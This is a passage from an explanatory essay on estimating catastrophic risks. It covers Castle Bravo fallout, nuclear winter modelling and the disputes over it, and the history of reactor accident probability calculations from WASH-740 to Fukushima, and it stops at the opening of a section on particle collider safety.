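The planners expected harmful fallout to stay within a downwind wedge 24 kilometres wide at its start and 800 kilometres long. They required the wedge to contain no inhabited islands. Eight minutes after the explosion, the cloud was about 100 kilometres across.

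Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even if Bravo had yielded 6 megatons, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the yield. Union, at 7 megatons, produced a cloud 72 kilometres across in ten minutes. The fallout is usually blamed on a shift in the wind, as it was by Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and by Wellerstein (2014) in *Castle Bravo at 60*, but Kunkle and Ristvet found that the forecast was within the normal margin of error. Both men worked for bodies with a stake in the reputation of the tests, but measurements support their argument about yield, since every Castle test at Bikini left some contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. A smaller yield would presumably have meant lower doses.

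The planners could have learned this from an earlier test. Ivy Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test, had also taken place on a coral atoll, in 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. Most of its fallout blew north over open sea, where nobody measured it. The monitors mapped only the small amount that fell on islands to the south, and many planners came to believe that Mike had produced very little. They evacuated nobody before Bravo, although they had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before Mike, when they knew even less.

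About five hours after the explosion, a white powder began to fall on Rongelap. Many people took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). Evacuation of the Marshallese did not begin until 3 March, two days after the test. Radiation staff estimated whole-body doses of 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik (a dose of several hundred rad can kill). Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders. The fallout also reached 28 Americans at a weather station on Rongerik and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One fisherman later died, and historians still disagree about whether radiation or his medical treatment killed him. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, public anger over Bravo helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

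### Could bombs poison the whole atmosphere?

Seven years before Bravo, Frederick Reines tried to calculate how many atomic bombs it would take to make the air everywhere lethally radioactive. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, started with the fission products from a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. He assumed they were spread evenly through a layer of air around the globe and calculated the gamma-ray dose to a person on the ground. He took a lethal dose to be about 500 roentgens, a unit that for this purpose is close to the rad.

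On the assumptions Reines considered most realistic, killing everyone would take about three bombs per person, or roughly seven billion bombs for the world's population of about 2.4 billion at the time. He thought this answer was probably good only to a factor of 20. Slow mixing of air between the northern and southern hemispheres might change the result by another factor of two, and he thought the effects he had left out, such as beta rays, plutonium and radioactivity induced in the surroundings, would matter less than that.

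A 20-fold error would hardly affect the conclusion. If the true number were 20 times lower, it would still be about 350 million Nagasaki-type bombs. The hydrogen bomb Bravo released as much fission energy as about 500 of these, so it would still take some 700,000 Bravos. The world's arsenals peaked in the 1980s at about 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them far smaller than Bravo.

Reines's answer is reassuring only about the question he asked. He knew that fallout would be much denser in some places until the air had mixed, and that his figures did not apply there. Rongelap was one of those places. He also based his figures on a dose that kills within weeks, though he noted that even radiation as weak as cosmic rays might be harmful, since it appeared to cause mutations in fruit flies.

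In 1958, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who later led the design of the Tsar Bomba, calculated the effect of very small radiation doses from carbon-14, far below 500 roentgens. He assumed that any dose can do harm, and found that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years. By that figure, the Tsar Bomba test will kill about 330,000 people.

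## The climate effects of nuclear war

Reines and Sakharov both calculated the worldwide harm that radioactivity from bombs could cause. Baum warns that smoke from burning cities might kill far more people through famine, but scientists took decades to work this out. According to Physics Today, a few studies in the mid-1960s mentioned the idea loosely. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. Turco, Toon and colleagues then calculated how cold the ground would get in their paper *Nuclear winter*, published in 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima.

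They modelled wars of several thousand megatons. In many of them, smoke and dust cut average light levels to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise" but thought that as little as 100 megatons on major city centres could keep land below freezing for months. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies that followed predicted less extreme cold but still found that a superpower war would be catastrophic for the whole planet.

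In a 1983 essay, the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five scientists behind that year's calculation, described the immediate effects of a single hydrogen bomb as "well known and well documented" (Sagan, 1983). In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at Stanford University, Brian Toon, another of the five, similarly says that deaths from blast, burns and prompt radiation are relatively easy to compute and could reach hundreds of millions. Deaths from a changed climate and the breakdown of society could be ten times higher, he says, but they are hard to predict because they come at the end of a long chain of causes.

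### From targets to soot

The climate effects of a nuclear war depend partly on what the bombs hit. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) describes a war in which two countries each drop 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on the other's most populated areas. Together the bombs yield 1.5 megatons, a tenth of the yield of Castle Bravo. But Bravo exploded on a coral reef, where there was very little to burn. Limiting a bomb's yield doesn't limit the smoke, because fires in a city can release many times more energy than the bomb that started them.

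The number of targets depends on decisions made during the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, assumes that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It warns that the actual number of explosions could be considerably lower or higher.

A nuclear blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire, and nobody knows how well a modern fire service would cope. The amount of fuel that burns also depends on the district. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science, they found that the world could cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city districts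 burned, and hardly at all if only suburbs did.

Scientists also disagree about how much soot the fires would produce. In 1990, Turco and his colleagues estimated 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc (cited in Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*). Toon notes that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

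### How high it rises and how long it stays

Soot in the lower atmosphere does little lasting harm to the climate, because rain and other processes remove most of it within weeks. Soot above about 12 kilometres is too high for rain and other weather to remove. Because soot is dark, it also absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. In the simulations by Robock and colleagues, soot that started just below the stratosphere rose almost to its top.

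Modellers measure how long soot stays in the atmosphere by the time it takes for the amount to drop to 37% of its starting value. Robock and colleagues calculated six years for 5 million tonnes of soot, compared with one year for the particles from a typical volcanic eruption. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated 8.7 years for the same amount of soot. Cheung and colleagues used a third model, with 12 to 24 million tonnes, and found a little over three years for the soot that rose highest. If the soot decreased by the same proportion each year, about 32% would remain after ten years using the 8.7-year figure, and about 5% using Cheung and colleagues' figure.

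### Cooling

Robock and colleagues found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for several years and reduce rainfall by about 9%. The world would still be 0.5 °C colder after a decade. Much of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain-growing regions, would cool by several degrees.

Studies of a war between the United States and Russia usually assume that it would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, found that this would still cause a nuclear winter. It would last longer than earlier models had predicted, because those models could not simulate smoke rising so high. Coupe and colleagues (2019) ran two climate models with 150 million tonnes of soot, and in both, summer temperatures stayed below freezing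 over much of the Northern Hemisphere. This agreement is good evidence about how the climate responds to soot, but not about whether a war would put that much soot into the upper atmosphere, because both simulations started from that figure.

The cooling has a physical limit, since smoke can't block more than all of the sunlight. The optical depth of a smoke layer, *τ*, measures how opaque it is, and the share of direct sunlight that gets through is *e*^(−*τ*). Turco and colleagues expected 100 megatons on cities to produce an average *τ* of more than 2 across the hemisphere. At a *τ* of 2, about 14% of direct sunlight gets through. Doubling the smoke reduces that to 2%, so the added smoke blocks only another 12% of the original light. The National Academies committee calls this effect saturation and thinks it may occur in a large war. Saturation limits how dark the sky can get, but a thicker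 layer of smoke would take longer to clear.

### Crops and deaths

Cold shortens the growing season, so some crops don't have time to ripen. A nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light. Mills and colleagues calculated ozone losses of 20% to 50% over populated areas after a war between India and Pakistan. In newer work presented at a conference in May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her team found that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia (reported in Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*).

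Xia and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, followed the chain all the way to deaths from famine. PeaceLink's *Steadfast Noon (e la possibile risposta russa)?* gives rounded figures for five regional wars:

| Bombs | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 260 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 930 million |
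| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |

Famine kills 10 to 18 times as many people as the bombs do. Across all five wars, each million tonnes of soot leads to 52 to 58 million famine deaths, so an error in the soot estimate would change the death toll by about the same proportion. For a war between the United States and Russia, SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* gives a figure of 5.3 billion people without enough food, which it describes as a scenario, not a prediction.

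The number of deaths also depends on how people respond to the food shortage, and a climate model can't predict whether governments would share grain or ban its export. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from October 2026, argues that even a limited war could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from any explosion.

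### How small disagreements multiply

Suppose two analysts study the same regional war and work through the chain in eight steps. At each step, the first picks a number 1.5 times the second's, a modest difference for this field. The figures below are invented but close to published ones. The row for deaths per million tonnes combines the last four steps: time aloft, cooling, crop losses and starvation.

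| Step | Low analyst | High analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs that hit cities | 80 | 120 |
| Fuel burned per bomb | 2.5 million tonnes | 3.75 million tonnes |
| Soot per tonne of fuel | 16 kg | 24 kg |
| Share of soot reaching the stratosphere | 50% | 75% |
| *Soot in the stratosphere* | *1.6 million tonnes* | *8.1 million tonnes* |
| Famine deaths per million tonnes of soot | 25 million | 127 million |
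| *Famine deaths* | *40 million* | *about 1 billion* |

The final answers differ by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, although the analysts disagreed by no more than 50% at any step.

This is the largest difference that eight such disagreements can produce, and it occurs only if the same analyst is higher at every step. If each step were equally likely to have its low or high value, independently of the others, the chance of eight high values would be 1 in 256. There would be a 71% chance of three to five high values, which would give a death toll of about 135 to 304 million. A risk estimate can therefore vary less than the table suggests, but an upper bound has to use the high value at every step because it can't rely on errors cancelling out. The steps also may not be independent, since a hotter fire could burn more fuel and lift the soot higher.

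Cooling isn't always proportional to the amount of soot. When Cheung and colleagues doubled the soot in their model from 12 to 24 million tonnes, the peak amount above about 15 kilometres rose from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes, because a denser cloud heats itself more. The average cooling in years 6 to 15 rose 3.6-fold, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C. In the first summer, the smaller amount of soot warmed the Earth's surface by about 0.4 °C on average, which nobody had reported before. The study is a preprint based on a single model, which represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot. Other groups will need to check whether the warming is real.

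### The dispute with Los Alamos

The sharpest disagreement is about how high the soot would rise. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), a Los Alamos study, simulated in turn the fireball, the fire and the climate for the war that Robock and colleagues had studied. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, within the 1 to 5 million tonnes that Robock and colleagues had assumed would reach the upper part of the lower atmosphere. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, and the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and Reisner and colleagues judged significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely".

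They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed at 9 to 13 kilometres, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore broadly agree about the effects of soot once it is high up. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb. This disagreement makes a far bigger difference to the chain above than a factor of 1.5, because if almost none of the soot reaches the stratosphere, there would be almost no famine, whatever the other numbers are.

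Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, and stopped the simulation too soon. All four choices would tend to keep soot low in the atmosphere. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the team ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads and pointed out that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was slow enough for a firestorm to form. They defended the short run because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere is emitted early. They agreed that condensation needed more research. They also accepted that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

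In its reply, the Los Alamos team describes its assumption that all of the burned fuel turned into soot as an upper bound. This assumption is conservative, but it limits only the amount of soot, not the height it reaches, which is what the two sides were arguing about. Unlike Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, the team exaggerated the danger at only one step and simulated the rest, so its final result is better read as an estimate than as an upper bound. The team also writes that critical gaps remain before anyone can meaningfully assess the probability of nuclear winter, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier "highly unlikely".

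Reisner and colleagues also supported their conclusion by pointing out that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions have not caused a nuclear winter, but these are poor analogues. Cheung and colleagues note that the Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only 2.5% was soot. That is about 22,500 tonnes of soot, less than 0.5% of the 5 million tonnes in dispute. Volcanic particles absorb much less sunlight than soot, so they don't heat up and rise in the same way.

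Ross, a historian, sees institutional interests behind the dispute. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found a severe danger, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have mostly questioned it. The laboratories benefit from spending on weapons, and nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Ross sides with the university scientists and complains that the laboratories don't work with them. He concedes that neither camp was politically neutral, and some critics in the 1980s accused Sagan's side of using science to advance a political cause. Teller, one of the sharpest critics, didn't deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there was too much uncertainty to know whether it would.

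These motives are a good reason to want independent checks, but we can't use them to determine how high smoke rises. The Livermore study also fits the pattern poorly, because it came from a weapons laboratory and still found substantial cooling when dense districts burned. Its result suggests that better data on what cities are made of could resolve part of the argument.

### The National Academies review

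In its June 2025 review, the National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future studies: a large war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. The committee did no modelling and did not link any scenario to an outcome, such as a temperature change or a number of deaths. At the launch, committee members said that only the larger scenarios were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They said the effects of the smaller ones would depend on the context.

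The committee's main finding is that uncertainty "accumulates over the entire assessment pathway", because each step adds to it. It considers the climate's behaviour relatively well understood. The weakest parts of the assessment are the fires and their smoke, how ecosystems respond, and how people choose targets and cope afterwards. Saturation could be a partial exception to this accumulation. If two very different amounts of soot both block nearly all the light, the disagreement about soot matters less for how dark it gets.

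The review also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its scope, so the harms it covers are only part of the total damage from a nuclear war.

To reduce the uncertainty, the committee wants research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. It also wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to coordinate work on better maps of the flammable material in cities. According to Toon, no federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026. Some university scientists have gone ahead without one. A 2026 paper by Harrison and colleagues, included in Rutgers University's publication list, makes their climate and impact model output available to others.

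### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, its first study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 experts and a mandate that includes radiation, climate, farming and public health. The panel first met in New York in September 2025, and another session was scheduled in Geneva for September 2026. In April 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of twenty members and said she expected the final report in 2027 (*Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November.

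Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor and bomb survivor who is one of the panel's deputy chairs, said he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. His claim goes further than the famine study by Xia and colleagues, whose worst case would still leave billions of people alive.

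## Reactor accidents and the calculation of accident probabilities

A nuclear power plant is easier to analyse than a nuclear war, because engineers have the plant's drawings and can count how often its pumps and valves fail. Calculations about nuclear war include steps nobody has observed, such as how a modern city burns after a nuclear explosion. The harm a plant can do also has a physical limit, since a reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains.

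That limit is very high. Judge McMillan, who toured a plant under construction in North Carolina, ruled on its risks in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). He put the fuel in each reactor at about 100 tons and its radioactive material at about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel is too dilute to explode like a bomb, and the main danger is heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, but the fuel's radioactive decay continues and at first produces about 7% of the reactor's full heat. If the cooling water stops, the fuel can melt within hours. Steam may then burst the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor.

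An accident could release all of a reactor's radioactive material only by turning the whole core into gas or fine dust and carrying it outside. Even at Chernobyl in 1986, where the reactor had no full containment building and burned for about ten days, only around a third of the radioactive caesium escaped. A regulator who planned for a full release would have had to keep reactors far from the cities that needed their electricity, and insurers could not have covered so large a loss.

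### A worst case without a probability

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to estimate the damage from a severe reactor accident. The Atomic Energy Commission published the study, usually called WASH-740, as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. The analysts assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that its emergency cooling and containment also failed. With a major city 30 miles downwind, they estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), up to 150,000 square miles could be contaminated, an area larger than Germany.

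WASH-740 was meant to give an upper bound, but its figures applied to a small reactor. When Brookhaven updated the study in 1965 for larger reactors, which contain more radioactive material, the worst-case estimate rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not publish the update.

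Congress had requested WASH-740 while it was deciding who should pay for an accident. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per plant because they had few reactors over which to spread the risk and no record for setting a price. A General Electric vice-president told Congress that he would recommend halting work on the company's Dresden plant in Illinois unless a law solved the problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million per accident. James Ramey, the congressional staff member who proposed the $500 million, later called that figure a compromise.

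The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for a reactor accident was equal to 8% of the property damage estimated in WASH-740. It limited how much victims could claim but had no effect on how much damage an accident could do. District Judge James McMillan struck down the cap, but the Supreme Court reversed his ruling in 1978. Chief Justice Burger accepted that "whatever ceiling figure is selected will, of necessity, be arbitrary", but held that Congress could still choose one.

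Nobody knew how likely a worst-case reactor accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC polled experts in 1957 and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). For the 1965 update, one contractor used the limited operating data to estimate that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean up to two accidents a year. A second method gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The highest figure was 20 trillion times the lowest, and the AEC's staff considered the estimates useless.

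### The maximum credible accident

Regulators still needed a way to decide which designs to approve, so they planned for the "maximum credible accident", the worst one they considered believable. This was usually a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. A designer had to show that the plant could survive it without exposing people nearby to more than a set dose of radiation. The AEC added this approach to its siting rules in 1962, and engineers later used the term "design-basis accident" for the events a plant must withstand.

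This rule is easier to apply than a limit based on the whole inventory, but it depends on someone's judgement of what is credible. Designers did not have to plan for combinations of failures that regulators thought too unlikely.

In 1966, reviewers of two large plants realised that a melted core might break through both the steel vessel and the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero", because everyone relied on the containment. Afterwards, he said, they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. An industry group responded that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The AEC mostly accepted the industry's solution of making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and it then needed to know how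 reliable the cooling was.

### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a leaking pipe, and follows what might happen next. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

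Suppose a reactor has a serious leak once in 100 years on average. It has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100), and the core melts once in a million years. If the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten, a large release occurs once in 10 million years.

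Now suppose that both pumps use the same electricity supply, which is dead once in every 1,000 times the pumps are needed. The cooling fails if the supply fails or if both pumps fail by themselves, so the two chances are added:

1/1,000 + 1/10,000 = 11/10,000.

The cooling is now 11 times as likely to fail. A third pump would hardly help, because it would need the same electricity. If the containment also depends on that supply, it fails at the same moment as the pumps:

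| What shares the supply | Cooling fails after a leak | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | once in 10 million years |
| Both pumps | about 1 in 900 | once in about 900,000 years |
| Both pumps and the containment | about 1 in 900 | once in about 100,000 years |

An analyst who overlooked the pumps' shared supply would underestimate the risk of a large release by a factor of 100, even with perfect data on every pump. Engineers call the failure of several components from a single cause a common-cause failure.

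Reactor makers had already disagreed with regulators over an error of this kind. In 1969, General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency was less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff estimated the shutdown system's chance of failure at about one in 1,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. If five safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, the chance of all five failing together is one in a quadrillion. A single defect shared by all five would make that figure meaningless. The chance that the argument behind General Electric's estimate is wrong is far larger than one in 400 trillion.

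### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the accident probabilities missing from WASH-740. The AEC's leaders hoped the results would reassure the public. Ramey, by then a commissioner, objected to calculating casualties at all: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He agreed to the calculation in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million.

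The August 1974 draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final version, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 1975, put it at one in 20,000. The study attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little of it to the large pipe break that regulators had planned for.

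WASH-1400 estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, but that an accident with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and cost $14 billion. The executive summary compared early deaths from nuclear accidents with deaths from other disasters, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The comparison left out later deaths from cancer, which made up more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the worst case. As the physicist Henry Kendall pointed out in McMillan's court, the accident that killed 3,300 people early would also cause about 45,000 of these later deaths.

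In March 1975, a workman's candle set fire to insulation at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire knocked out much of the cooling. The accident showed that one fire could disable several safeguards at once, a risk the study had treated as minor. The operators prevented a meltdown by improvising with a pump designed for another purpose. The study's calculation did not count such improvisation in the reactor's favour.

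### The Lewis committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review of WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the logic of fault and event trees was sound. They could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Those bounds were about a factor of five either way, which would put the chance of a core melt between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

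They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They also argued that no fault tree can be complete, because nobody can list every way a complex machine might fail. A member of Rasmussen's team told McMillan that they had found some 130,000 possible accident sequences and narrowed them to ten.

The operating record was too short to settle the question. If *N* reactor-years pass without an accident, the true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, which would support an upper bound of about one in 100 per reactor per year. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that fault trees could show with much confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

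Industry researchers disagreed about whether WASH-1400 had overstated or understated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that it had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also concluded that WASH-1400's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the Lewis committee's main criticism.

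### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to small leaks and human error, although WASH-1400 had identified both as important. Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021) reports no detectable health effects and a clean-up cost of about $973 million. The accident restored much of WASH-1400's reputation because the study had correctly identified this type of accident.

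The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that WASH-1400 did not cover. When its cooling water boiled, the reproduction factor of the chain reaction rose. During a test on 26 April 1986, the operators had switched off several safety systems and pulled out most of the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods entered the core first and briefly increased the power, and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the rods in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was. An analyst who counted the shutdown system only as a safeguard would have missed that it could also cause an accident.

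At Fukushima in Japan, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off outside power, and a 14-metre tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Multiplying the generators' failure rates would have given a tiny probability of losing so many at once, but one wave disabled them together. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built defences against one. Radiation killed nobody in the first weeks, but the local authorities attribute more than 2,000 later deaths to the evacuation and its hardships.

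### Calculated and observed rates

The world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years by 2025. At WASH-1400's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had about one core melt. There were three, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately, and some small early reactors also had fuel damage. If the expected number is one, the chance of three or more independent accidents is about 8%. The chance of five or more is about 0.4%, but the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. The record therefore suggests that WASH-1400's rate was too low for the world's reactors overall, but does not prove that it was wrong for the American plants it described.

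Core melts also differ enormously in cost. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found an extremely heavy tail in the costs of nuclear accidents and incidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. For events after Three Mile Island, the chance that the cost exceeded *x* fell roughly as *x* to the power −0.5 or −0.6. An accident ten times as costly is therefore only three or four times rarer, and the average cost is infinite unless there is a limit to how costly an accident can be. Their models gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

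Two disasters largely determine that result, and one of them happened in a type of reactor that most countries never built. The costs also depend on political choices, such as how long to keep people away from their homes. The study could not measure how much safety had improved since Fukushima, so its forecast could be too high.

### Current practice

The NRC's benchmarks are now one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release. It also considers the older design-basis rules and safety margins, so a low calculated risk alone is not enough for approval. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 reactors operating in the United States in 2020, the rate is about one in 19,000 per reactor-year, almost the same as in WASH-1400.

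The government's indemnity powers under the Price-Anderson Act run until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the money available for a single accident at more than $16 billion, most of it from other reactor owners. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion in damage, so the fund would cover about 8% of the damage from a similar accident, the same share as the original cap in 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

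An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. Changing that assumption would alter the number of cancers predicted from a release but would not make a meltdown less likely.

### What the calculation needs

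Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees mainly to find weak points, and calculating absolute risks only where there were enough data. WASH-1400 had found, for example, that a problem with one type of valve contributed most to the risk of a core melt in pressurised-water reactors, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. The finding was useful even if the overall probability was wrong, because engineers only needed to know that the valve mattered more than other parts.

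To calculate the overall probability of an accident, analysts need a settled design whose connections they can trace, including shared cables, shared floors and operators' habits. They also need many hours of records for each kind of part. Pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rate, but floods that disable every pump at once are too rare for that. Accidents and near misses show analysts which connections they overlooked, but accidents can do serious damage. The AEC's staff once set a goal that each individual type of accident should happen less than once in 10 million reactor-years. To show from experience alone that one type met this goal, operators would have to run 1,000 reactors for about 30,000 years without such an accident. Developers are now seeking licences for reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, and most of these designs have few operating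 records from which to estimate failure rates.

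## Particle colliders and the destruction of the Earth

Physicists can judge the safety of a new particle collider from a much longer record than engineers have for a new type of reactor, because particles from space have been hitting each other, and planets and stars, for billions of years. If those collisions never caused a disaster, similar ones in a laboratory should be safe too.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and steers them into each other. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei, *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also discussed another disaster, involving a hypothetical form of matter. He called that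 disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments set off a surge of media inquiries.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. Their review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), concluded that evidence, theory or both firmly ruled out all of them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, later faced the same questions about its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008.

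### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

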